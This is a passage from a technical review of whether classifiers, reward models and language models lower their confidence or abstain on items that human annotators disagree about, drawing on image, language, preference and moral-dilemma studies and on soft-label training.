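Above the threshold, the networks hardly ever disagreed with one another, but people still did. The remaining entropy on FER+ was 0.156, which is what one dissenting vote out of ten would produce. On CIFAR-10H it was 0.057, between the values for one dissenting vote out of 51 (0.042) and two for the same class (0.072). The 0.156 and 0.057 are averages, so people could still have been sharply divided on a few images.

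Singh and Pakrashi say that the images people found ambiguous largely end up above the threshold. That fits CIFAR-10H, where images above the threshold hold nearly two thirds of the total vote entropy, but not FER+, where they hold less than a third. The threshold does better than chance on both datasets. On CIFAR-10H, it removes 36% of the vote entropy by abstaining on 16% of the images, while abstaining on a random 16% would remove about 16%. On FER+, it removes 69% by abstaining on 51% of the images.

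### One vote in 51

The figure of 50.4% depends on a very strict definition of agreement, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 makes an image count as disputed. If everyone agreed about every image but pressed the wrong key 2% of the time, all 51 answers would be correct for only 0.98^51, or 36%, of the images. The other 64% would count as disputed, which is the same as the actual share.

Random slips at that rate can't explain all the disagreement, though, because they would produce an average entropy of only about 0.04, and the observed average was 0.075. The dissenting votes also tended to fall on related classes, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. But the share of images that really divide people must be well below 64%. Cheng and colleagues described people as unanimous on more than 80% of the images in the same dataset, so they presumably used a looser definition of unanimity.

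The correlations are less sensitive to this problem because they use the amount of disagreement, though stray votes still add noise. With at most ten votes per face, even a network that predicted the true vote shares exactly would not reach a correlation of 1.

The networks were also small by current standards, and the largest was a ResNet-50. A larger network might recognise disputed images better, or it might predict the usual label with even more certainty. Neither this study nor the others in this section tested an energy score. The softmax results don't show how an energy score would behave, because the two scores can respond differently to a tie.

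### Why the scores did better on faces

Singh and Pakrashi link the stronger correlations on FER+ to how its labels were made. The FER+ training labels were majority votes of several people, while each CIFAR-10 training image had a single label not decided by such a vote. They add that training on one label per image gives a network no information about ambiguity, so standard practice should produce networks that confidently agree with one another.

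The first part of this explanation is plausible, since a majority vote of ten people can still go either way when they are closely divided over a face. However, the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it is correct. People disagreed far more about faces than about objects, which makes a correlation easier to detect. The networks were also much less accurate on faces, with the two MobileNets scoring about 78% on FER+ and 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10H. A fairer test would train the same network on the same faces twice, once with the majority votes and once with the dataset's original labels, which weren't majority votes.

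Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, came closer to such a test by changing the labels while keeping the images and the type of network the same. They used CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N (another relabelling of CIFAR images) and ImageNet-16H, which contains ImageNet photographs with added noise. They measured a network's uncertainty by running it several times with some units randomly switched off and taking the entropy of the combined prediction. The table shows the Pearson correlation between this entropy and the entropy of the votes. Isotonic regression adjusts the probabilities after training, and soft labels are training targets that keep each label's share of the votes.

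| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| Training with some soft labels | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Mendes and colleagues found weak but statistically significant correlations between the network's uncertainty and human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. They had expected a strong correlation and wrongly concluded that there was none. A correlation of 0.35 means that the network's uncertainty accounts for about 12% of the variation in human disagreement.

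Soft labels raised the correlation on all three datasets, which supports the idea that the labels matter, but the increase was small. CIFAR-N had only about four to six votes per image, so its measure of disagreement was imprecise. ImageNet-16H had no more votes per image, yet its correlation was much higher, perhaps partly because the noise added to its photographs made the same ones hard for both people and networks.

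The correlation was weakest, between 0 and 0.10, on images that people classified correctly and the network got wrong. Mendes and colleagues found that the correlation did not vary consistently with difficulty, but on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H it was lowest on these images for every method they compared. This would happen if the network's uncertainty on these images came from its own limitations. It could also result from selecting images on which most people agreed, which leaves less disagreement to predict.

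### Why calibration against the majority misleads

Engineers often calibrate confidence against majority labels to make it more trustworthy. On disputed items, this can make confidence match people's votes less closely. Baan and colleagues built an ideal predictor from the ChaosNLI votes, and it had a calibration error of 0.25 when measured against majority labels. Reducing that error would move its confidence away from the votes.

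The predictor's accuracy is perfect, so its calibration error is 1 minus its average confidence. Its confidence on each item is the most popular answer's share of the votes, which averages 75%. To reach zero error, the predictor would have to report a confidence of 1 on every item, including those where people split 60–40. With a threshold of 0.8, it would then never abstain, whereas the original version would abstain on every 60–40 item.

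ChaosNLI is an unusually hard test, because its creators chose sentence pairs on which at most three of the five original annotators agreed. Baan and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, on about 1,500 of these pairs, and it matched the majority label on 74% of them. Fitting a temperature reduced the average gap between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the votes from 0.30 to 0.21, but it improved calibration far more than it improved the match with the vote shares. After the adjustment, the model had fewer very bad matches with the votes, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. A single temperature flattens the probabilities on every item, whether or not people disagree about it.

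To estimate how closely a model could realistically match the full vote, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the share for each label as a prediction. They did this twice and compared how the errors were distributed over the items, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The two samples' error distributions differed by 0.004. RoBERTa's differed from the first sample's by 0.688 before temperature scaling and by 0.611 afterwards. A small group of people therefore predicts the full vote far better than RoBERTa does, and temperature scaling hardly changes this.

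### Token probabilities in language models

More recent language models show a similarly loose relation on such tasks. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, tested 13 models that accept both text and images on 225 pairs of sentences, then replaced the first sentence of each pair with the photograph it described. The same five people judged both versions. The researchers computed the entropy of the softmax over the logits of the three answer letters. Its median rank correlation with human uncertainty, measured by vote entropy or self-reported confidence, was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for photographs. With only five votes per item, vote entropy is a rough measure, which would weaken any correlation with it.

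Most of the models were more uncertain about the photographs than about the text, although people did not clearly disagree more about the photographs. The models were also less accurate on the photographs, so their extra uncertainty may mostly reflect the difficulty of the task.

Annotators who disagreed were still fairly confident. In the text version, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 6 was 5.39 when all five annotators agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. A model that perfectly imitated a typical annotator's confidence would therefore be only slightly less confident on disputed items. To detect the dispute, it would have to estimate how answers vary between people.

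The best evidence for token probabilities comes from opinion polls. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave 2,998 survey questions to ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared the models' uncertainty with the spread of the public's answers. Several measures of entropy, including entropy over the answer options, correlated with that spread at 0.5 or higher in every model. Softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely token, was less dependable, and its correlation was below 0.3 in at least one model.

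However, the models could not predict which answers people preferred. Their top choice matched the public's between 27% and 43% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing, and their ranking of the options was essentially random. It is odd that the models' entropy correlated with the poll's when their rankings did not. Part of the correlation may come from the number of options, which varied between questions, since a longer list allows more entropy in both the poll and the model.

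*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 30 models and a wider range of questions, found weaker results. The correlations were generally positive but only weak to moderate, and they depended on the task and the model. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions weakened the correlations. Simple linear models trained on the networks' internal activations predicted human uncertainty better than the output logits did. As with the apple leaves and flowers, the network seems to contain information that is missing from its logits.

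### Other signs of hesitation

Three studies from 2026 found that language models show more uncertainty on items that people disagree about. The studies measured stated confidence, chosen answers and disagreement between models, so their results don't show that a softmax or energy score would fall on these items.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, asked three small models to judge whether students had shown, in a maths conversation with a chatbot, that they understood a point. Each model also stated the probability that its judgment was correct. Three experts made the same 2,100 judgments and split two to one on 213 of them. Cohen's d in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

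| Model | Stated confidence, experts unanimous | Stated confidence, experts split | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.53 |

The effect for Claude Haiku is large, with a d of 1.16. If its confidence followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79 for telling split judgments from unanimous ones. The same calculation gives about 0.65 for Gemini, which used only three different confidence values.

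Even a large effect leaves many disputed cases undetected at a practical threshold. Burleigh selected a threshold of 0.77 for Claude Haiku, which sent 139 judgments to a larger model. Even if the experts had split on all 139, 74 of the 213 split judgments would have stayed with Haiku. He also warns that something else, such as the length of a conversation, may both lower the models' confidence and make the experts' task harder. The experts agreed well on every criterion, so the study provides little evidence about tasks where disagreement is common.

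The legal study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), let models choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of giving a definite answer. Three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. All ten models chose the "unknown" option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. The paper shows the size of the increase only in a chart.

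Part of this increase comes from the study's design, which offered only three options. When all three annotators differed, one of them must have chosen "unknown", so a model that copied a randomly selected annotator would choose it a third of the time on those questions. The result may therefore show that models and people both choose "unknown" when an opinion contains little evidence on a question, rather than that models respond to disagreement between readers who chose definite answers.

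In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label 100 texts from each. The three researchers also labelled the same texts. They measured disagreement between the models by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one of the 13 differs from the rest, 0.26 when two do, and close to 0.5 when they split almost evenly.

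In the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average rose from 0.075 on texts that everyone labeled the same way to 0.250 on texts that people labeled differently. In the other seven, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, human agreement beyond chance rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people.

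Nakamura and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models is a useful sign of ambiguity, which seems to contradict the conclusion about the eight image classifiers. Yet disagreement between models was roughly three times higher on disputed items in both studies, although they measured it differently. That is enough to help a researcher choose which texts to review first, but not enough for a system that must notice every dispute, since all eight image classifiers still agreed on most of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people.

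## What happens when the options are judged by preference or morality?

Developers usually adjust chat models using a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. They train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Some comparisons have a right outcome, for example when one answer contains a false statement, but many depend on taste, and moral choices often depend on values. People who disagree with the majority on questions of taste or values aren't necessarily wrong.

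### A reward model as a two-class classifier

A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn rewards into preferences, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), which is the softmax formula with the two rewards as logits. The larger of the two probabilities is therefore the reward model's softmax confidence. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, and confidence reaches 0.8 when the rewards differ by 1.39.

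Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on people's choices. As with other classifiers, the ideal confidence in the majority option therefore matches its vote share if the training data include each person's choice, and exceeds it if the data keep only majority labels.

Giving each answer only one number also hides disagreement. Two answers should get equal rewards if everyone considers them equally good, but also if half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Confidence would be 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish indifference from sharp disagreement.

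### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement among annotators in two preference datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators judged each pair a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. A one-point difference between the two answers counted as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant one.

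A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release had excluded examples with high disagreement, so its training data contained less disagreement than the annotators had expressed.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. The table shows the main causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

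| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals or warnings about safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone could prefer either answer without making an error. The percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently classified the same pairs, but errors clearly explain a minority of the disagreements.

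### Equally confident on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, then tested both on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows average softmax confidence.

| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
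|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when annotators diverged as when they agreed, and most confident when people had significant preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower on the diverging pairs. In both datasets, confidence fell much more on ties. A system that referred its least confident comparisons to a person would therefore mostly refer pairs that people consider equally good, and would decide many of the divisive ones itself.

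Training on every label lowered confidence for all the groups but hardly helped to separate them. The model may have been unable to tell which pairs would divide people, so this result is not necessarily a counterexample to the idea that a model trained on individual answers estimates vote shares. On MultiPref, the version trained on all labels had an average confidence of 0.647 over the whole test set and predicted individual annotators' choices with 64.8% accuracy. It was therefore almost perfectly calibrated on average, like the network described earlier that outputs 0.75 for everything. The version trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.762 but an accuracy of 66.3%, so it was clearly overconfident about individual choices. A larger reward model, or one trained on more data, might separate the pairs better.

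Researchers also use language models as judges, asking them to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner for 73.1% of the agreed pairs in MultiPref and 73.8% of the diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. The experiment didn't measure the probabilities behind these verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judge was less confident on diverging pairs.

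### Predicting a spread of rewards

To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to output the mean and variance of each answer's reward across people. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. Differences below −0.5 indicate a preference for B, with the same cutoffs.

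Here are two invented pairs with the same mean reward for both answers. The Bradley-Terry model would give each pair a confidence of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Significantly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Training adjusts the means and variances so that these predicted shares match the annotators' choices. The loss also accounts for people's tendency to rate similar answers alike, which reduces the spread of the difference. To find divisive pairs, the researchers took the difference between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result suggests disagreement. They chose the multiple using 500 labelled pairs.

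They also trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict how often annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and used the predicted probability of the extreme ratings, 1 and 5, as the sign of disagreement. The table shows accuracy in predicting preferences and AUROC for identifying pairs with significantly diverging preferences.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
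|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain on MultiPref comes from a poor baseline. Its AUROC of 0.438 means that low confidence was slightly associated with agreement, so treating high confidence as the sign of disagreement would have given 0.562. The new models do detect disagreement, but with AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.648, they would still miss many divisive pairs or raise many false alarms.

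Even a weak detector can help people decide what to check first. The researchers used the model that predicts ratings to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive their answers were likely to be. Among the top 50, they found 21 where people could disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and eight where the request was unclear. The benchmark's automatic judge preferred the answer that complied in all 21 cases.

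### Energy on a reward model

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, applied the energy score to a reward model by using the two rewards as logits:

E = −log( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) )

They tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. To create unfamiliar inputs, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages over the three languages.

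| Translated text | Reward model's accuracy | Energy, AUROC | Energy, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Energy did better than chance, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the English pairs also accepted at least 60% of the translated ones. A change of language is easy to detect by other means.

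In another test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries or the prompts. When the summaries were moderately damaged, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its softmax confidence, so it became overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the text was close to nonsense. Energy detected the damaged text better than softmax confidence did. Damage to the prompts had little effect on accuracy or confidence, even when they were entirely random words, so the reward model seems to have judged the summaries largely without regard to the text they summarised.

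As in an ordinary classifier, the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards, which energy depends on. That level can vary from prompt to prompt because training never compares answers to different prompts. This may be one reason energy was worst at detecting translated prompts, although the reward model's general insensitivity to prompts could also explain it.

Where the level does carry information, it may reflect quality more than familiarity, because training raises the rewards of preferred answers. Suppose two good English summaries have rewards of 4 and 3, and two bad ones have rewards of −2 and −3. Softmax confidence is 0.73 for both pairs, but the energies are −4.31 and 1.69. An energy threshold could therefore reject the bad pair as unfamiliar even if the training data contained many similar summaries.

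The translation test doesn't show how energy responds to disagreement. Translating two summaries into French changes how familiar they are to the model, but it gives bilingual readers no obvious new reason to disagree about which is better.

### What repeated answers reveal about confidence

Research on moral choices mostly counts a model's repeated answers instead of reading its output probabilities. If the model replies directly with "A" or "B" at temperature 1, each answer is a random draw from its softmax probabilities, so the counts estimate those probabilities. If the probability of "A" were 0.95, the model would answer "A" 60 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Sixty identical answers therefore suggest a confidence above 0.95, which would pass most thresholds.

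Mixed answers are harder to interpret. If a model reasons before answering, its reasoning might lead to A in half its runs and B in the other half, with softmax confidence in the final letter close to 1 every time. So although unanimous answers are good evidence of high confidence, divided answers don't guarantee that a confidence threshold would make the system abstain.

### Ambiguous moral scenarios

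*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 language models on the MoralChoice survey. The survey has 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous scenario, a revolutionary leader must decide whether to continue a revolution that could free many people but get others imprisoned or killed.

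The researchers wanted the total probability of all the replies that express a given choice. There are too many possible replies to add up, and several companies did not give access to token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the total from repeated answers at temperature 1. For each ambiguous scenario, they asked the question in three styles, with the two actions in both orders, and collected ten answers to each version, 60 in total.

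Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. This is evidence that a model's answers can become less certain when a moral question has no obvious answer. However, seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Claude, usually had a clear preference even in the ambiguous scenarios, with their answers splitting about 80–20 on average. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to prefer the same actions.

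Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models opinions that carried over to ambiguous cases. That would fit the way reward models favour one side of a divisive pair. But the survey only compared existing models, which also differed in size and training data, so it can't establish the cause.

Two features of the survey limit what it implies for abstention. Some models answered one version of a question consistently but gave a different answer to another version. A model that always picks the action listed first would have a confidence near 1 on every version, although its 60 answers would split evenly between the actions. The researchers also designed the ambiguous scenarios to be difficult but did not measure how people would vote on them, so the survey doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty rises with disagreement among people.

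### Newer models and changes of context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 60 answers per scenario at temperature 1. Newer models were generally more decisive than older ones, and most tended to follow the moral rule at stake, such as "do not kill".

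They compared some of the models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. A scenario counted as close if each action received between 30% and 70% of the answers. By this measure, 60% of the scenarios were close for people, but at most 20% were for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models. With so few scenarios, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large. These models answered directly, without extended reasoning, so their one-sided answers suggest that their output probabilities were one-sided too. A confidence threshold would therefore have let them answer many of the scenarios that divided people.

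Some small, older models gave close answers about as often as people did, but they matched people's overall preferences on only 30% to 35% of the scenarios. Their close answers seem to have come mostly from noise. Making a model less certain would not have solved the problem alone, because the model also has to be uncertain about the right cases.

The main experiment changed details known to affect human judgment. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The researchers made the benefits of killing the leader explicit, described the hostages' terrified screams, or replaced the hostages with the reader's own family. Each kind of change typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People also became more willing to break it, but they responded most to a personal relationship, while most models responded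 most to explicit benefits.

Being decisive on the original scenario did not make a model less sensitive to these changes. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 rarely gave close answers at first, but they often reversed their choice when an emotional detail or an explicit benefit was added. A system could therefore answer both versions confidently and give opposite recommendations, without its confidence score indicating that the choice depended on a detail people weigh differently.

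Sauter and Schirmer used output probabilities in only one part of the study, where they applied a softmax to the logits of "A" and "B" to learn how to increase or decrease this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test whether the resulting confidence fell when people disagreed.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times at temperature 1, and the researchers compared its answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

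People made the less common choice 17.3% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these answers reflect the models' output probabilities, even Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its usual choice an average probability of about 0.94, so it would rarely have abstained at a threshold of 0.8. This inference is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer.

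The models' decisiveness matters more because they did not always agree with most people. They agreed when one patient was better on every attribute, but in several contested cases most of the models consistently chose a different patient than most people did. For instance, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

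Having to choose a patient could have hidden the models' uncertainty, so Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People used it regularly across the questions, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting new decisions by the same people rose from 58% to 77% without the coin-flip option, and from 45% to 66% with it. The models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

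Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. The figures don't quite show this, because they compare the model with one person at a time. Suppose that on each question, 20% of people would flip a coin. A model that copied this rate exactly would still choose a patient in 80% of the cases where the person flipped a coin, and 80% of its own coin flips would be on decisions where the person chose a patient. A better test would compare the model's rate of indecision on each question with the rate among many people.

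### Dilemmas from everyday life

The Moral Dilemma Dataset comes closer to such a test because it has an average of 32 human judgments on each of its 1,618 dilemmas. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each model to judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then measured the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. If 55% of people and 89% of a model's answers accept the behaviour, for example, the gap is 0.34.

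At temperature 1, the average gap for the GPT models was about 0.25. It was small when nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 0.34 on the most evenly divided dilemmas. On those, 50% to 60% of people chose the majority answer, so a model that always gave the same answer would have had a gap of at least 0.4. The models' answers therefore varied somewhat, but much less than people's.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers prepared the dilemmas. To make it harder for models to recognise posts from their training data, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post and kept only the roughly 7% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. People voted on the original posts, so the models may have lacked details that influenced those votes.

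The gap between GPT-4o mini's answers and the votes rose from 0.25 to 0.34 at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Sampling narrowed the gap, but any random variation would have helped on evenly divided dilemmas.

The models' explanations also covered a narrower range of values than people's did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values mentioned in the models' explanations, compared with 35% for the ten most common values in people's explanations.

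Russo and colleagues used this difference to design a remedy called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They classified the values in people's explanations into 60 types and estimated how common each type was for each topic, such as family or work. Each time they asked a model for an answer, they drew a few values at random from the topic's distribution and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. One prompt might emphasise honesty and the next compassion, so the answers could differ for reasons similar to people's.

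This reduced the average gap to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative, which combined answers from several models. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 is suspiciously low, because with about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probability of answering "acceptable" would miss the human share by about 0.07 on average through chance alone. The researchers also estimated the value distributions from all the explanations in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas, so the gap may be larger on new dilemmas.

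The improvement comes from using many different prompts, so it doesn't mean that the model is less confident on any one of them. The model could be nearly certain that the behaviour is acceptable when told to value compassion, and just as certain that it isn't when told to value honesty. Each answer could pass a confidence threshold, so to abstain on such a dilemma, a system would have to ask about it under many profiles and count how the answers split.

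## What would make abstention respond to disagreement?

Softmax confidence follows the labels a network trains on, so the most direct remedy is to change the labels. Developers can keep every annotator's answer and train the network to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. They can also train a separate model to predict disagreement and use its output to decide when to abstain.

### One training step on a 60–40 item

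With soft labels, the loss is still cross-entropy, but every class counts in proportion to its votes:

loss = −sum over all classes k of (vote share of k) · log p(class k)

The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the vote share. Suppose 60% of annotators chose A and 40% chose B, and the network currently gives A a probability of 0.9. The table shows one gradient descent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

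| | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Target for A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Loss before the step | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| Slope for A's logit | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Slope for B's logit | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| A's lead, before and after | 2.20 → 2.40 | 2.20 → 1.60 |
| Softmax confidence after the step | 0.917 | 0.832 |

A second step with the soft label lowers the confidence to 0.757, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain. With the majority label, confidence keeps rising towards 1. Training on the individual answers one at a time has the same average effect as the soft label, because the slopes for A's logit, −0.1 for 60% of the answers and +0.9 for the other 40%, average to the soft label's +0.3. The energy score may still miss the split with either method.

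### What soft labels gained

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on three datasets, training small classifiers on fixed features from larger pretrained networks. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, and POPQUORN, a set of texts rated for politeness, has about seven. The third dataset was 1,103 CIFAR-10H images selected to cover the whole range of disagreement. The table shows accuracy and KL divergence, which is the soft-label loss minus its lowest possible value. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match with the votes and 0.31 for the network above before its first step.

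| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels improved the match with the votes on every dataset without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. The correlation between the network's entropy and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in human disagreement.

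Collecting more votes also corrects wrong labels, which could explain some of the gains reported for soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of making them soft. They asked 480 people to relabel MNIST digits and Mukhoti and colleagues' artificial ambiguous digits, with about six people per image. For each possible digit, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". A network had labelled the artificial digits, and people's most common answer differed from its label on about a third of them.

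The table shows results for LeNet, a small image network, on the artificial digits that people labelled differently. Accuracy here means agreement with people's most common answer.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels from a network | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority labels | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Relabelling and soft labels each contributed about half of the gain in accuracy. Soft labels also made LeNet's confidence follow human doubt more closely. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the probability of the labelled digit and the share of people who were unsure was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues measured this over the last five passes of training, so the correlation may be weaker on new images. They also warn that results for digits and small networks may not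 carry over to photographs or language.

### Crowd-Calibrator

Soft labels helped less with hate speech. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained the language model RoBERTa-large on posts with one to five votes each. When trained on majority labels, the model was mostly confident whether or not the annotators had agreed, and whether or not its prediction was correct. Soft labels spread the confidence scores out more, but the scores for most disputed posts were still high. They concluded that confidence is generally not lower on disputed items.

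Their soft labels may have contributed to this result. Because the posts had so few votes, they applied the softmax to the vote counts instead of using each label's share of the votes. A 4–1 vote and a 3–0 vote then both give the majority label a probability of 0.95, so the network gets the same target for a disputed post as for a unanimous one.

They therefore left the classifier as it was and added a second model to estimate how people would vote. The resulting system, Crowd-Calibrator, works as follows:

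1. The base classifier, trained on majority labels, computes its class probabilities.
2. A crowd estimator uses the base classifier's internal features to predict the vote shares.
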